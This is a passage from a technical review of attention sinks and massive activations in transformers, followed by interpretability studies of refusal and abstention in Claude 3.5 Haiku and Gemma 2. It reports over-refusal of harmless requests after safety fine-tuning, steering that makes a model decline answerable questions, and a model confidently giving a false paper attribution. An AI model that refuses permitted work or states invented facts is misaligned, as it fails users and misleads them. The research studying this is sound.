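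To test the circuit, they changed one part at a time and measured how strongly tokens in the second half of each text attended to the first token, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11. The 300 test texts were each 40 tokens long and included ordinary language, mathematics problems and code.

| Change to GPT-2 | Average attention to the first token | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
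| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 | 45% |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 0.017 | 3% |
| Processed position signals 1 and 2 swapped after the first feed-forward layer | 0.035 | 6% |
| Raw position vectors 1 and 2 swapped at the same point | 0.557 | 99% |
| First token's own embedding set to zero | 0.561 | 100% |
| All feed-forward layers skipped | 0.283 | 50% |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 | 18% |
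| Key weights for dimensions 138, 378 and 447 set to zero | 0.367 | 65% |
| Key weights for three random dimensions set to zero | 0.563 | 100% |

In GPT-2, erasing the word barely changed the sink, while replacing the position vector nearly eliminated it, so the sink depends on position rather than on the word. The two swaps show that later layers respond to the processed signal rather than to the raw position vector. The massive activations strengthen the sink but don't fully account for it, since 65% of the attention remained after the three massive dimensions were removed from the keys.

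Another experiment on the same model changed only dimension 447, which has the largest value, at the first position. Scaling it up slightly, just after normalisation, increased attention to the first token in 99.9% of heads and positions from layers 4 to 11. Scaling it down had the opposite effect. The result is so uniform because almost all queries in those layers have a positive dot product with the key weights for dimension 447. The experiment used one short prompt and small changes, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how much of the sink depends on this dimension. The value in dimension 447 reaches about 3,000, and most of that growth happens in the feed-forward part of layer 2, so the first layer only begins the amplification.

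Other models have sinks but lack some part of this circuit. Llama has no query biases. Sinks also form in transformers without feed-forward layers, and Gu and colleagues found them in transformers without positional encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training can build a sink from whatever parts an architecture has, and that a method for weakening sinks in one model may fail in another.

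### Where the large values come from in newer models

Three accounts from 2026 examine newer designs. They are partly compatible because they address different stages: how the model detects the first position, which layer amplifies it, and what triggers the amplification.

Peng and colleagues propose that models recognize the first position through a circuit in the first two layers, in which attention gives that position a distinctive output and the feed-forward layers amplify it. To test whether this circuit needs the special start token, they removed the token from several models and measured the share of heads with a sink, using the threshold of 0.3.

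In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the start token lowered the share from 94% to 89%, and the whole drop came from the first two layers. From the third layer on, the share was about 95% with or without the start token, because the sink formed again on whichever token now came first. The model's prediction error rose only from 2.66 to 2.79, far less than in the small models from which Barbero and colleagues removed the start token.

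In Mistral 7B, by contrast, the share of heads with a sink fell from 87% to 2% without the start token, and prediction error fell slightly. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, in which each position can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. On their account, the first position is often out of reach during training, so the model learns to rely on the start token's embedding. They did not test this explanation, but the result shows that the two-block circuit is not universal.

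They also trained models with about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, with force-sink masking. This method reserves a few dimensions of the residual stream for the first position. Those dimensions are set to zero at every other position, and the first position has zeros in all the remaining dimensions. Later layers can then identify the first position without large values. At one learning rate, the share of heads with a sink rose from 54% to 71%, and average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 52.3% to 54.6%.

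Peng and colleagues infer that forming a sink early helps training, but their other results don't fit that inference well. Among the standard models, the one with the fewest sinks (33% of heads) had the highest average accuracy, 54.0%. A model with gates on its heads' outputs had almost no sinks and matched force-sink masking. The masking may help for a different reason, for instance because the feed-forward layers no longer have to produce extreme values.

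In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigate where the amplification happens, mainly in Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba that has no start token. Up to layer 7, the first token's vector is about as long as the others. In layer 7, the normalisation before the feed-forward part magnifies the first token more than the rest, because its values are concentrated in dimensions with large learned weights. The feed-forward part then enlarges it by a factor of hundreds or more. Shi and colleagues call the layer where this happens the massive emergence layer, and report finding one in models of several sizes and families. Its location varies, and in Qwen3-4B it is well beyond the first two layers. The amplification also doesn't always happen in a single layer, since Sun and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B uses two.

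After this layer, the first token's vector keeps almost the same direction across layers and inputs. Shi and colleagues argue that this limits how well attention can adapt to a text. To let the direction vary more, their method, WeMask, zeroes some dimensions of the first token's input to each later attention layer. It chooses the dimensions with the largest normalisation weights, and the mask rate is the share of all dimensions it zeroes.

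In a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned to follow instructions, masking 10% of the dimensions of the first token's vector raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9. Masking all of them reduced it to 37.9. A model fine-tuned with all dimensions masked from the start scored 62.2. The original model depends heavily on the first token's vector, but fine-tuning with the mask in place can make up for most of the loss. The gain from partial masking is small, although scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 20.3 to 22.0 when 30% of the dimensions were masked.

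The method also affected refusals. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on safety data, which made it refuse too many harmless requests. Masking 70% of the dimensions without further training raised its score on XSTest, a test of exaggerated refusals, from 66.2 to 74.0. It also lowered the model's score on SORRY-Bench, which uses harmful requests, from 3.2 to 2.7 (lower is better). Editing the vector behind the sink can therefore change how often a model refuses. But masking 70% of a vector that most heads attend to could affect refusal in many ways, and Shi and colleagues did not test whether dormant heads were involved.

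Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, look for the trigger inside the amplifying layer. They challenge Sun and colleagues' assumption that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged for tokens with massive activations. If it did, the vectors before and after SiLU would have a cosine similarity close to 1 and similar lengths. Of the six models that Mao and colleagues checked, only Llama 2 7B came reasonably close, with a similarity of 0.97. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the similarity was 0.23, and SiLU shrank the vector to 16% of its length.

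They propose that a single dimension of the feed-forward layer's input controls the amplification. In Llama 3.2 1B it is dimension 894. In an example made of random tokens, the first token had a value of 8.8 there, and all its other values were below 2 in size. If $x$ is the value in this dimension and $x$ becomes large, the output approaches

$$x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\, \omega_j$$

where $\omega_j$ is a column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ scaled to length 1, and $\alpha_j$ depends only on the weights. SiLU decides which columns take part, since it shuts off those with negative gate weights for this dimension. This removes the need to assume that SiLU leaves everything unchanged. For dimension 894, one column accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients, and that column already has the shape of a massive activation.

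To test the trigger, Mao and colleagues gave the layer random inputs with a few large values. Massive activations appeared in the output when they moved the largest value to dimension 894, but not when they moved it to either of two other dimensions. They identified a corresponding dimension in all six models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. In some models, the value in that dimension must be strongly negative instead of positive, and in five of the six, two or three columns contribute to the effect.

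To link the trigger to attention, they then overwrote dimension 894 of the first token in ten ordinary sentences. The first token normally received 89% of the attention in the next layer, on average. This dropped to 46% when they set the dimension to −7.5 or lower, and the massive activations were gone at −25. Some of that 46% is unavoidable because the average includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always 100%.

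However, attention stayed near 89% for every value from −2.5 upwards, including zero. If the sink needed a large positive value, setting the value to zero should have weakened the sink. Either other dimensions can sustain the amplification, or the sink can survive with much smaller activations. The experiment shows that a strongly negative value can switch the sink off, but not that the sink depends on a high value in this dimension.

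### Whether massive activations cause sinks

Shi and colleagues hold that massive activations, not softmax, cause sinks. The strongest evidence that massive activations cause sinks comes from direct edits to trained models. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) held three massive dimensions of Llama 3 8B at fixed values, and the sink disappeared. A measure of how much repeated attention can temporarily amplify differences between positions rose from 1.4 to 7.4, which suggests that the sink had been damping those differences. Li found that GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, which use a different kind of normalisation, produce sinks by other means. This agrees with the GPT-2 circuit, where much of the sink survived without the massive dimensions.

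These edits show what a trained model depends on, but not why training produced that dependence or whether a model trained differently would have it. They also leave some doubt about which effect of the massive activation matters, because removing it changes both the length and the direction of the first token's vector, and attention depends mainly on direction.

Shi and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B already has an attention sink in layer 7's attention part, which runs before that layer's feed-forward part creates the massive activation. They attribute this early sink to the direction of the first token's vector, which is already fairly fixed by then. If they are right, massive activations strengthen and preserve this sink but do not start it.

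Sun and colleagues tested whether models need massive activations by training 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation. One variant also normalises the output of each attention and feed-forward layer, which limits how much a layer can add to the residual stream. A second variant of this design normalises the inputs to only the queries and keys. A third replaces RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, a bounded function that acts on each entry separately, so one huge entry cannot shrink the others. The table also includes two changes to training.

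| Model or training change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Outputs normalised as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Outputs normalised, inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Twice as much training data | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| No training on the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

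With DynamicTanh, the largest activation was 25 times smaller than in the standard model, but more heads had a sink. Massive activations are therefore not necessary for sinks in general, and suppressing them did not make the models worse at predicting text. The experiment does not show whether sinks in standard models depend on them. Sun and colleagues say that the DynamicTanh model makes the first token distinctive in another way, so its sinks may work differently from those in Llama. This is compatible with Li's result, because a trained model can depend on a component that a differently trained model would replace with something else.

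Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, reverse the usual explanation. They ask why training would make activations so large when normalisation removes most of the effect of their size, and they base their answer on the gradients that training uses to adjust the weights. A gradient describes how the prediction error would change if a vector changed slightly, and training computes gradients backwards from the output.

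If $g_t$ is the gradient of a head's weighted average at position $t$, the gradient of the value at position $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

Attention weights scale both the information passed forwards and the gradients passed backwards. Suppose that 1,000 later positions each give the first token 60% of their attention and that their gradients share a component. The first token's value then receives 600 times that component, while the value of a token that gets 0.1% of the attention from each position receives it only once. Chen and colleagues call this concentration of gradients a gradient sink.

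A large activation counteracts this. When a gradient $g$ passes backwards through RMSNorm, the result has a length of at most

$$\frac{\max_i |\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\|g\|$$

where $\gamma_i$ are the learned weights and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the input's entries. Making the input 100 times as large lowers this limit by a factor of 100. On this account, massive activations are a response to attention sinks during training, and they keep the first token's gradients from disturbing earlier layers.

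Chen and colleagues measured gradients in models they had trained themselves and in four open models with up to 9 billion parameters. At the input to attention, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the values and, to a lesser extent, the keys. The open models were already trained, so their measurements don't describe the gradients during the original training.

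They tested the idea by training models with V-scale, a modification that weakens the gradients through the values. Attention sinks remained and in some layers became slightly stronger, but massive activations shrank considerably. V-scale also makes the values somewhat smaller in the forward pass, so they ran a control that changed only the gradients, and it had the same effect. This is good evidence that gradients through the values contribute to massive activations, but it doesn't show that attention sinks are the original cause, because every version had sinks.

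*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a related result in Pythia-410M. Gates on the attention heads' outputs reduced attention to the first token, the gradients of its value, and the massive activations. Because all three fell together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the others to fall.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* objects that the gradient account sets only a minimum size. An activation might grow until it reduces the gradients enough, but the account includes no penalty for growing further, so it predicts neither a peak nor a later decline. Yet in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, doubling the training data halved the largest activation while sinks became more common. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* also supports an earlier proposal that Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, explains why the large values fall in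 a few single dimensions. Adam adjusts the size of each parameter's updates separately, which favours growth along individual dimensions over growth in an arbitrary direction. This would not explain why massive activations concentrate on the first token.

The model that Sun and colleagues trained without the first 1,024 positions had few sinks, but its largest activation was ten times that of the standard model. This result is a problem for both sides, because massive activations were not enough to produce the usual number of sinks, and they grew even though there seemed to be fewer sinks to create gradient pressure. But the sink metric covers only the first 64 tokens, so sinks later in a text could have created the pressure without being counted.

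The two causal claims can both be true. When a trained Llama model processes text, its massive activations help produce the sink. During training, gradients from the sink may have caused those activations to grow. The distinction matters for editing models, because deleting massive activations from a trained Llama model can destroy its sinks, whereas models trained without them usually still develop sinks.

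## Models built with an explicit way to switch heads off

If attention heads use the first token because softmax gives them no other way to write nothing, they should stop using it when they have another way. Researchers have tested this by training models with a built-in off switch and comparing them with similar models without one. The switch can be an extra term in the softmax denominator, a separate weight for each token, or a gate on the head's output.

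### Four designs

Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, a blog post, proposed the smallest change, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

In the earlier example of four irrelevant tokens that each score −10, adding 1 to the denominator reduces the total weight from 1 to about 0.00018. With four scores of 0 the total is 0.8, and with four scores of +10 it is almost exactly 1. The total now depends on the absolute level of the scores, but the ratio between any two tokens' weights is unchanged.

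The formula is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. Because that score is fixed, the real tokens need lower scores for a head to stay off in longer texts. If 10,000 tokens all scored −10, their total weight would be 0.31. Miller predicted that the change would remove the extreme activations that make models hard to compress, but reported no experiments.

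A learned sink score replaces the 1 with $\exp(b_h)$, where $b_h$ is a number that head $h$ learns during training:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b_h) + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) starts $b_h$ at zero, so every head begins with Miller's formula and can then move away from it. If $b_h$ rises to 5, a single relevant token needs a score above 5 to get more than half of the weight. A key bias instead gives the head a learned key $k^*_h$ with a value vector of zero, so $b_h$ becomes $q_i^\top k^*_h/\sqrt{d}$. Because this depends on the query, the head can switch off more strongly at some positions than at others.

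Unnormalised sigmoid attention drops the denominator and computes each weight separately:

$$\mathrm{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \sigma(s_{ij})\, v_j, \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Four scores of −10 again give a total weight of about 0.00018, but four scores of +10 give almost 4, because the tokens no longer share a fixed amount of weight.

An output gate leaves softmax alone and scales the result:

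$$\mathrm{output}_i = W_O \Big( g_i \odot \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j \Big), \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_g x_i)$$

The attention weights still sum to one, but if every entry of $g_i$ is 0.01, the head writes only 1% of its usual update, wherever it attends. The gate depends on the vector at the current position, so the same head can be off at one token and on at the next.

### Key biases and sigmoid attention

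Gu and colleagues added a key bias, which is an extra key with a value of zero, to their small models. It drew the sinks away from the first token and removed the massive activations, and the prediction error was almost the same, at 3.72 compared with 3.73 without it. When the extra key had a larger value, the sink returned to the first token and the massive activations came back. Adding a learned vector to each head's output instead of an extra key made little difference. 17.5% of heads then had a sink on the first token, compared with 18.2% in the standard model.

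A learned token placed at the start of every text also attracted the sinks, as the key bias had, but it developed massive activations of its own. This is plausibly because the model still has to compute the token's keys and values from its residual stream, whereas each head stores its key bias directly. This explanation fits the evidence that massive activations help ordinary models build a constant key for the first token.

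In the experiments, unnormalised sigmoid attention nearly eliminated sinks and also prevented massive activations. Its prediction error was slightly lower than softmax's in the 60-million-parameter models (3.70 against 3.73) and slightly higher at a billion parameters. Off switches of this kind can therefore remove both phenomena in models of these sizes with little or no increase in prediction error.

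### Gates on the output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared many kinds of gate in larger models. Each model had 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 400 billion tokens. The table shows the average share of attention that went to the first token, not the share of heads with a sink. The largest activation is the maximum in each layer, averaged over layers.

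| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On each entry, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values, before averaging | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On each entry, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
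| On each entry, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The gate that never falls below 0.5 is a useful control because it has nearly the same form as the most effective gate but cannot close. With this gate, the first token kept almost all of its attention. A gate that is the same for every input also left most of the sink in place. It can weaken a head but can't switch it off for one token and on for the next. A gate shared by all heads, which can't switch them off separately, left most of the sink in place too. These failures support the no-op account more strongly than the successes do, because they show that a gate replaces the sink only if it can let individual heads do nothing for particular tokens.

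A gate on the values depends on the token that a head attends to, not on the token it is updating. This gate cut the largest activation to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. It may help the model shrink the first token's value directly, without a massive activation, while the heads' spare attention must still go to some token. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks can exist without massive activations, which agrees with the normalisation experiments by Sun and colleagues.

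Sun and colleagues also tested gates in their 7-billion-parameter models. When the gates depended on the current vector, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 4.5% with a gate on each entry, and to 6.4% with one gate per head. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to about 200. Gates that were the same for every input left 41% to 44% of heads with a sink. A gate that depended only on the token's original embedding, and not on the preceding text, left 31%. They interpret the sink as a substitute that a model learns when its architecture doesn't provide a gate.

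Chance can also affect how strong a sink becomes. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports three training runs of the same tiny model, with the same data and schedule, in which the sink received 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of the attention. Comparing two single runs could therefore be misleading, at least in very small models. Chance is less likely to explain the gate results, because two groups found similar drops in different models and the gates that couldn't replace a sink had much weaker effects.

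### Whether an off switch makes models better

Gating lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 in the models Qiu and colleagues trained, and raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%. Only part of this improvement seems to come from switching heads off. The gate that could not close still produced almost half of the improvement in perplexity, and normalising each head's output without a gate produced about two thirds.

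Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to nonlinearity. In a standard head, the value matrix and $W_O$ act one after the other, so they are equivalent to a single matrix, which limits what the head can compute. A gate or normalisation between them removes that limit. The models that Sun and colleagues trained lost nearly all their sinks, but perplexity barely changed, falling from 10.1 to 10.0 with the best gate.

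Gates helped more clearly at a high learning rate and on texts longer than those used in training. A 48-layer model without gates failed to train at a learning rate of 0.008, while the gated version reached its best perplexity at that rate. Qiu and colleagues also took models trained on texts of 32,000 tokens and extended them to 128,000 by changing their positional encodings. On RULER, which tests how well models use information in long texts, the extended model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens with gates and 31.7 without them. Before the extension, the two models had nearly equal scores at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5), so sinks did little harm within the training length. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a sink depends on a particular distribution of attention scores, which the change of encoding disrupts.

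### Released models

Several developers have released models whose attention heads can switch off. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every attention head in these two open models has a learned bias in the softmax denominator that lets the head "pay no attention to any tokens". The models' layers alternate between attending to the whole text and attending to a window of 128 tokens.

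Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 309 billion parameters that follows the same design. Of its 48 layers, 39 use a 128-token window. To test the sink score, Xiaomi trained 32-billion-parameter models on 250 billion tokens:

| Model | MMLU | BBH (reasoning) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer attends to the whole text | 57.3 | 54.7 | 34.2 |
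| Mostly 128-token windows, no sink score | 54.9 | 52.4 | 36.9 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, with sink score | 58.3 | 56.1 | 36.9 |

The sink score more than made up for the loss from short windows on MMLU and BBH but made no difference on GSM8K. An off switch may be especially useful with short windows because most positions in a long text cannot attend to the first token. Gu and colleagues found that heads with windowed attention use the first token as a sink while it is within the window, but typically don't form a new sink on the first token of each later window. Xiaomi's comparison measured benchmark scores, not attention patterns, so it doesn't test this explanation.

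Qiu and colleagues belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, and newer Qwen models use output gates. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 combine gated softmax attention with linear attention. In Qwen3.5, three linear-attention layers precede each gated softmax layer.

### Hybrid models with linear attention

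Linear attention replaces the growing store of keys and values with a matrix of fixed size. In a common form, the layer updates this matrix $S_t$ at each token and reads from it with the query:

$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad \mathrm{output}_t = W_O S_t^\top q_t$$

$F_t$ determines how much of the old matrix remains. These layers have no softmax weights that must sum to one, so they have no spare weight to place on a sink. But a fixed-size matrix can't store every detail of a long text, so hybrid models keep some softmax layers, usually called full attention in this context.

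In ordinary transformers, researchers can usually find the sink by finding the token with the largest activation. Su and colleagues found that this is less reliable in hybrids. The sink token often ranked lower in activation size, and the token with the largest activation changed more often from layer to layer. They therefore identified the sink by the attention it received from later tokens, then followed that token's activations through the model.

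The sink token's activation still followed a regular pattern, almost always peaking within each run of linear-attention layers immediately before the next full-attention layer. Su and colleagues found this in 99.4% to 100% of cases on 500 texts. They tested models with five kinds of linear attention, each in two sizes, in which one layer in twelve used full attention. Other tokens often peaked in the same place, but much less sharply. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model using Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, the sink token's activation there was about 8 times its highest value in the earlier layers of the run, compared with about 1.2 times for other tokens.

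In one case that Su and colleagues traced, layer 11 wrote a large value into the sink token's vector. The token attracted attention in layer 12, which used full attention, and layer 12 then cancelled most of the value with an update of opposite sign. In Llama, by contrast, such values persist through most of the layers. When Su and colleagues trained models with the full-attention layer in a different place, the large value moved with it. When they used full attention more frequently, the activations stayed high between the full-attention layers, as in an ordinary transformer. These results suggest that massive activations serve the softmax layers, and that a model can create them just before they are needed.

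In hybrids that Su and colleagues trained, output gates on the full-attention layers greatly reduced the spikes, but small peaks remained. The released Qwen3.5 models also have such peaks, despite their gates. Gates may therefore not suppress massive activations in every architecture as fully as in Qiu and colleagues' models, where the activations nearly disappeared.

Hybrids without these gates can depend heavily on the spikes. In six Gated DeltaNet models, Su and colleagues set the first token's four largest values to zero at the input to each full-attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy fell most on tasks that involve finding information in a text. It dropped from 36.9% to 4.3% on the hardest of three such tests, but only from 70.1% to 66.8% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge. When they zeroed four random values instead, in two of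 the models, performance stayed near normal.

### What these models could reveal about refusal

Comparing models with and without an off switch could test whether sinks affect refusal or steering. The comparisons by Gu, Qiu and Sun and their colleagues measured prediction error and, in some cases, benchmark scores, but not refusal rates or responses to steering vectors. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse harmful requests and tested them with disallowed requests and jailbreaks, but those results can't isolate the effect of the models' sink scores because refusals also depend on training data and methods. A direct test would need two models that differ only in the off switch, both given the same safety training and tested on the same harmful requests.

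The formulas suggest that steering could act differently in a gated model. A vector added to the residual stream changes $x_i$, and therefore the gate $g_i$, so it could switch a head on or off without changing where the head attends. In a standard model, a vector added only at the current position can't scale a head's output there in this way, because it can change that output only through the attention weights or that position's own value.

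## The default "can't answer" response in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, handles an unfamiliar name differently in plain text and in conversation. Lindsey and colleagues invented the name Michael Batkin and gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which it continued with "Pickleball". When they instead asked in a user message which sport he plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

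A pre-trained model typically makes this guess because text that begins this way usually goes on to name a sport. Fine-tuning then trains the model not to guess when it replies as an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the circuit that causes this change in behavior.

### Unknown and known names

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the next token on a single prompt. These describe a replacement model, in which transcoder features stand in for Haiku's feed-forward layers, so the graphs only supply hypotheses about Haiku. To test these hypotheses, they changed the features' activations in Haiku itself.

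The graph for the Batkin question contains two competing paths at the first word of the apology. One starts from features related to sport and makes the name of a sport more likely. The other, which has the larger effect, runs through a group of "can't answer" features and makes "I apologize" more likely. In other conversations, the "can't answer" features activate when the assistant disputes the premise of a question or says it lacks the information to answer.

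Lindsey and colleagues describe these features as active by default because they receive input directly from features that activate on almost any conversation between a user and an assistant. Their activation is increased by "unknown name" features, which get input from the tokens of the name and from a general feature for first names. The "unknown name" features therefore also appear to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

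Lindsey and colleagues then asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and Haiku answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker on this prompt. Features related to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. As a simplification, the activation $c$ of that group behaves like

$$c = \max(0,\; d + u - k)$$

where $d$ is the input from the conversation format, $u$ the input from the "unknown name" features and $k$ the suppression from the "known" features. For Batkin, $k$ is close to zero and $c$ stays high. For Jordan, $k$ is large enough to cancel most or all of the rest.

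The word "Basketball" comes from other paths, one leading from the Jordan features and another promoting sports in general. Recognising a name therefore removes the obstacle to answering and may also supply an answer, but nothing in this circuit guarantees that the two effects occur together.

### Interventions that worked and interventions that failed

Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it reply with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may explain why these replies are so unlike the usual apology.

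Other interventions did not work as the graphs predicted. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku refuse. In the simplified formula, this could happen if $k$ stayed larger than $d + u$, but Lindsey and colleagues do not offer this explanation. They also needed intervention strengths that were quite high compared with the features' activations on the original prompts. They conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism.

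The effects on Haiku's replies are better evidence than the effects on other features. The method holds activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer, so any change in features before that layer matches the graph's direct effects by construction. The replies are not guaranteed to match the graph, and the "unknown name" test failed on the replies.

### When a familiar name leads to a false answer

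When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-author. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Haiku study, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

The Batson reply came from nearly the same circuit as the Batkin reply. The "can't answer" features were active and received input from assistant-related features and two features for unknown names. None of the "known answer" features were active. Activating them made Haiku invent an answer, and activating them more strongly increased the effect.

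On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these features, which raised the activation of the "can't answer" features and, with enough inhibition, made Haiku refuse.

In this case the circuit seems to respond to the name rather than to whether the model can answer the question. Once the "can't answer" features are suppressed, the rest of the model produces the most plausible title it can. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a guess based on familiarity. The Karpathy prompt is a single case, so it shows one way a false answer can arise but not how often this happens.

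### Entity recognition in Gemma

The Haiku study built on earlier work with Google's open Gemma 2 models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) tested the base model's knowledge of basketball players, films, cities and songs with prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

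They then looked for sparse-autoencoder features that are active on the last token of one kind of name and not the other. For the unknown kind, the separation score of feature $j$ is

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names on which the feature is active. They computed the score separately for each type of entity and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature that scored 0.8 for players but 0.1 for songs would therefore lose to one that scored 0.4 for everything. The chosen "known entity" feature activates on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown entity" feature activates on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

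Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, but used them to steer the chat model. They added the unknown-entity direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. In the 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the refusal rate on questions about unknown entities to almost 100%. It also made the model decline to give LeBron James's birthplace, which it gave without steering. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent a birth date for a non-existent player, Wilson Brown.

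In a separate test, they edited every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction $d$:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d\, d^\top$$

Refusals fell considerably. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reused a distinction the base model had already learned. This agrees with the account of Haiku, in which fine-tuning connects familiarity with a name to the decision to answer. However, activating a feature for unknown names produced refusals about a famous player in Gemma but not in Haiku. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

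The Gemma features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads in later layers, such as head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20, copy an entity's attributes to the final position. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the name reduced the heads' attention to the name, even when the entity was known, and adding the known-entity direction increased that attention. The edit presumably changes the key that each head computes from the name's last token. The attribution graphs for Haiku could not have revealed this effect, because the replacement model copies its attention patterns from the original run.

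A head that attends less to the name has to attend more to other tokens. Ferrando and colleagues measured only the attention to the name, so their experiment doesn't show whether these heads attend to an attention sink instead when the name is unfamiliar. If they do, that would connect a head's no-op to a model's abstention.

### Whether the model uses the feature

The Gemma experiments steered the model by adding a vector about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. If the two are perpendicular, their sum is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ times as long as the original, so the next normalisation shrinks everything else in the residual stream to about 45% of its usual size. The effect of this steering may have little to do with how the model normally decides to abstain, as with the oversized vectors that Shih and colleagues tested.

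Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this possibility in the 2-billion-parameter chat model. They first confirmed the published results. The known-entity and unknown-entity features distinguished the two kinds of entity with scores of 0.87 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When steered with the unknown-entity feature, the model went from abstaining on 132 of 400 questions about unknown entities to abstaining on 316. Che and Li count a reply as an answer if it gives one, even when it also expresses doubt. Under the original rule, which searches replies for stock phrases, the count after steering would have been 369.

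They then measured how far the steering moves the feature. A sparse autoencoder computes a feature's value by taking the dot product of the residual-stream vector with an encoder vector $w$ and adding a constant. Steering adds $\alpha d$ to the residual-stream vector, which changes the value by $\alpha\, w^\top d$. With $\alpha = 400$ and $w^\top d \approx 0.28$, the change is about 113. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the value without steering had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7.

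To separate the effect of the feature from the effect of such an extreme value, Che and Li set it directly at the last token of the name, using 400 new questions:

| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Questions on which the model abstained |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 148 (37.0%) |
| 15.5, near the top of its natural range | 154 (38.5%) |
| 117.8, the value that steering reaches | 196 (49.0%) |

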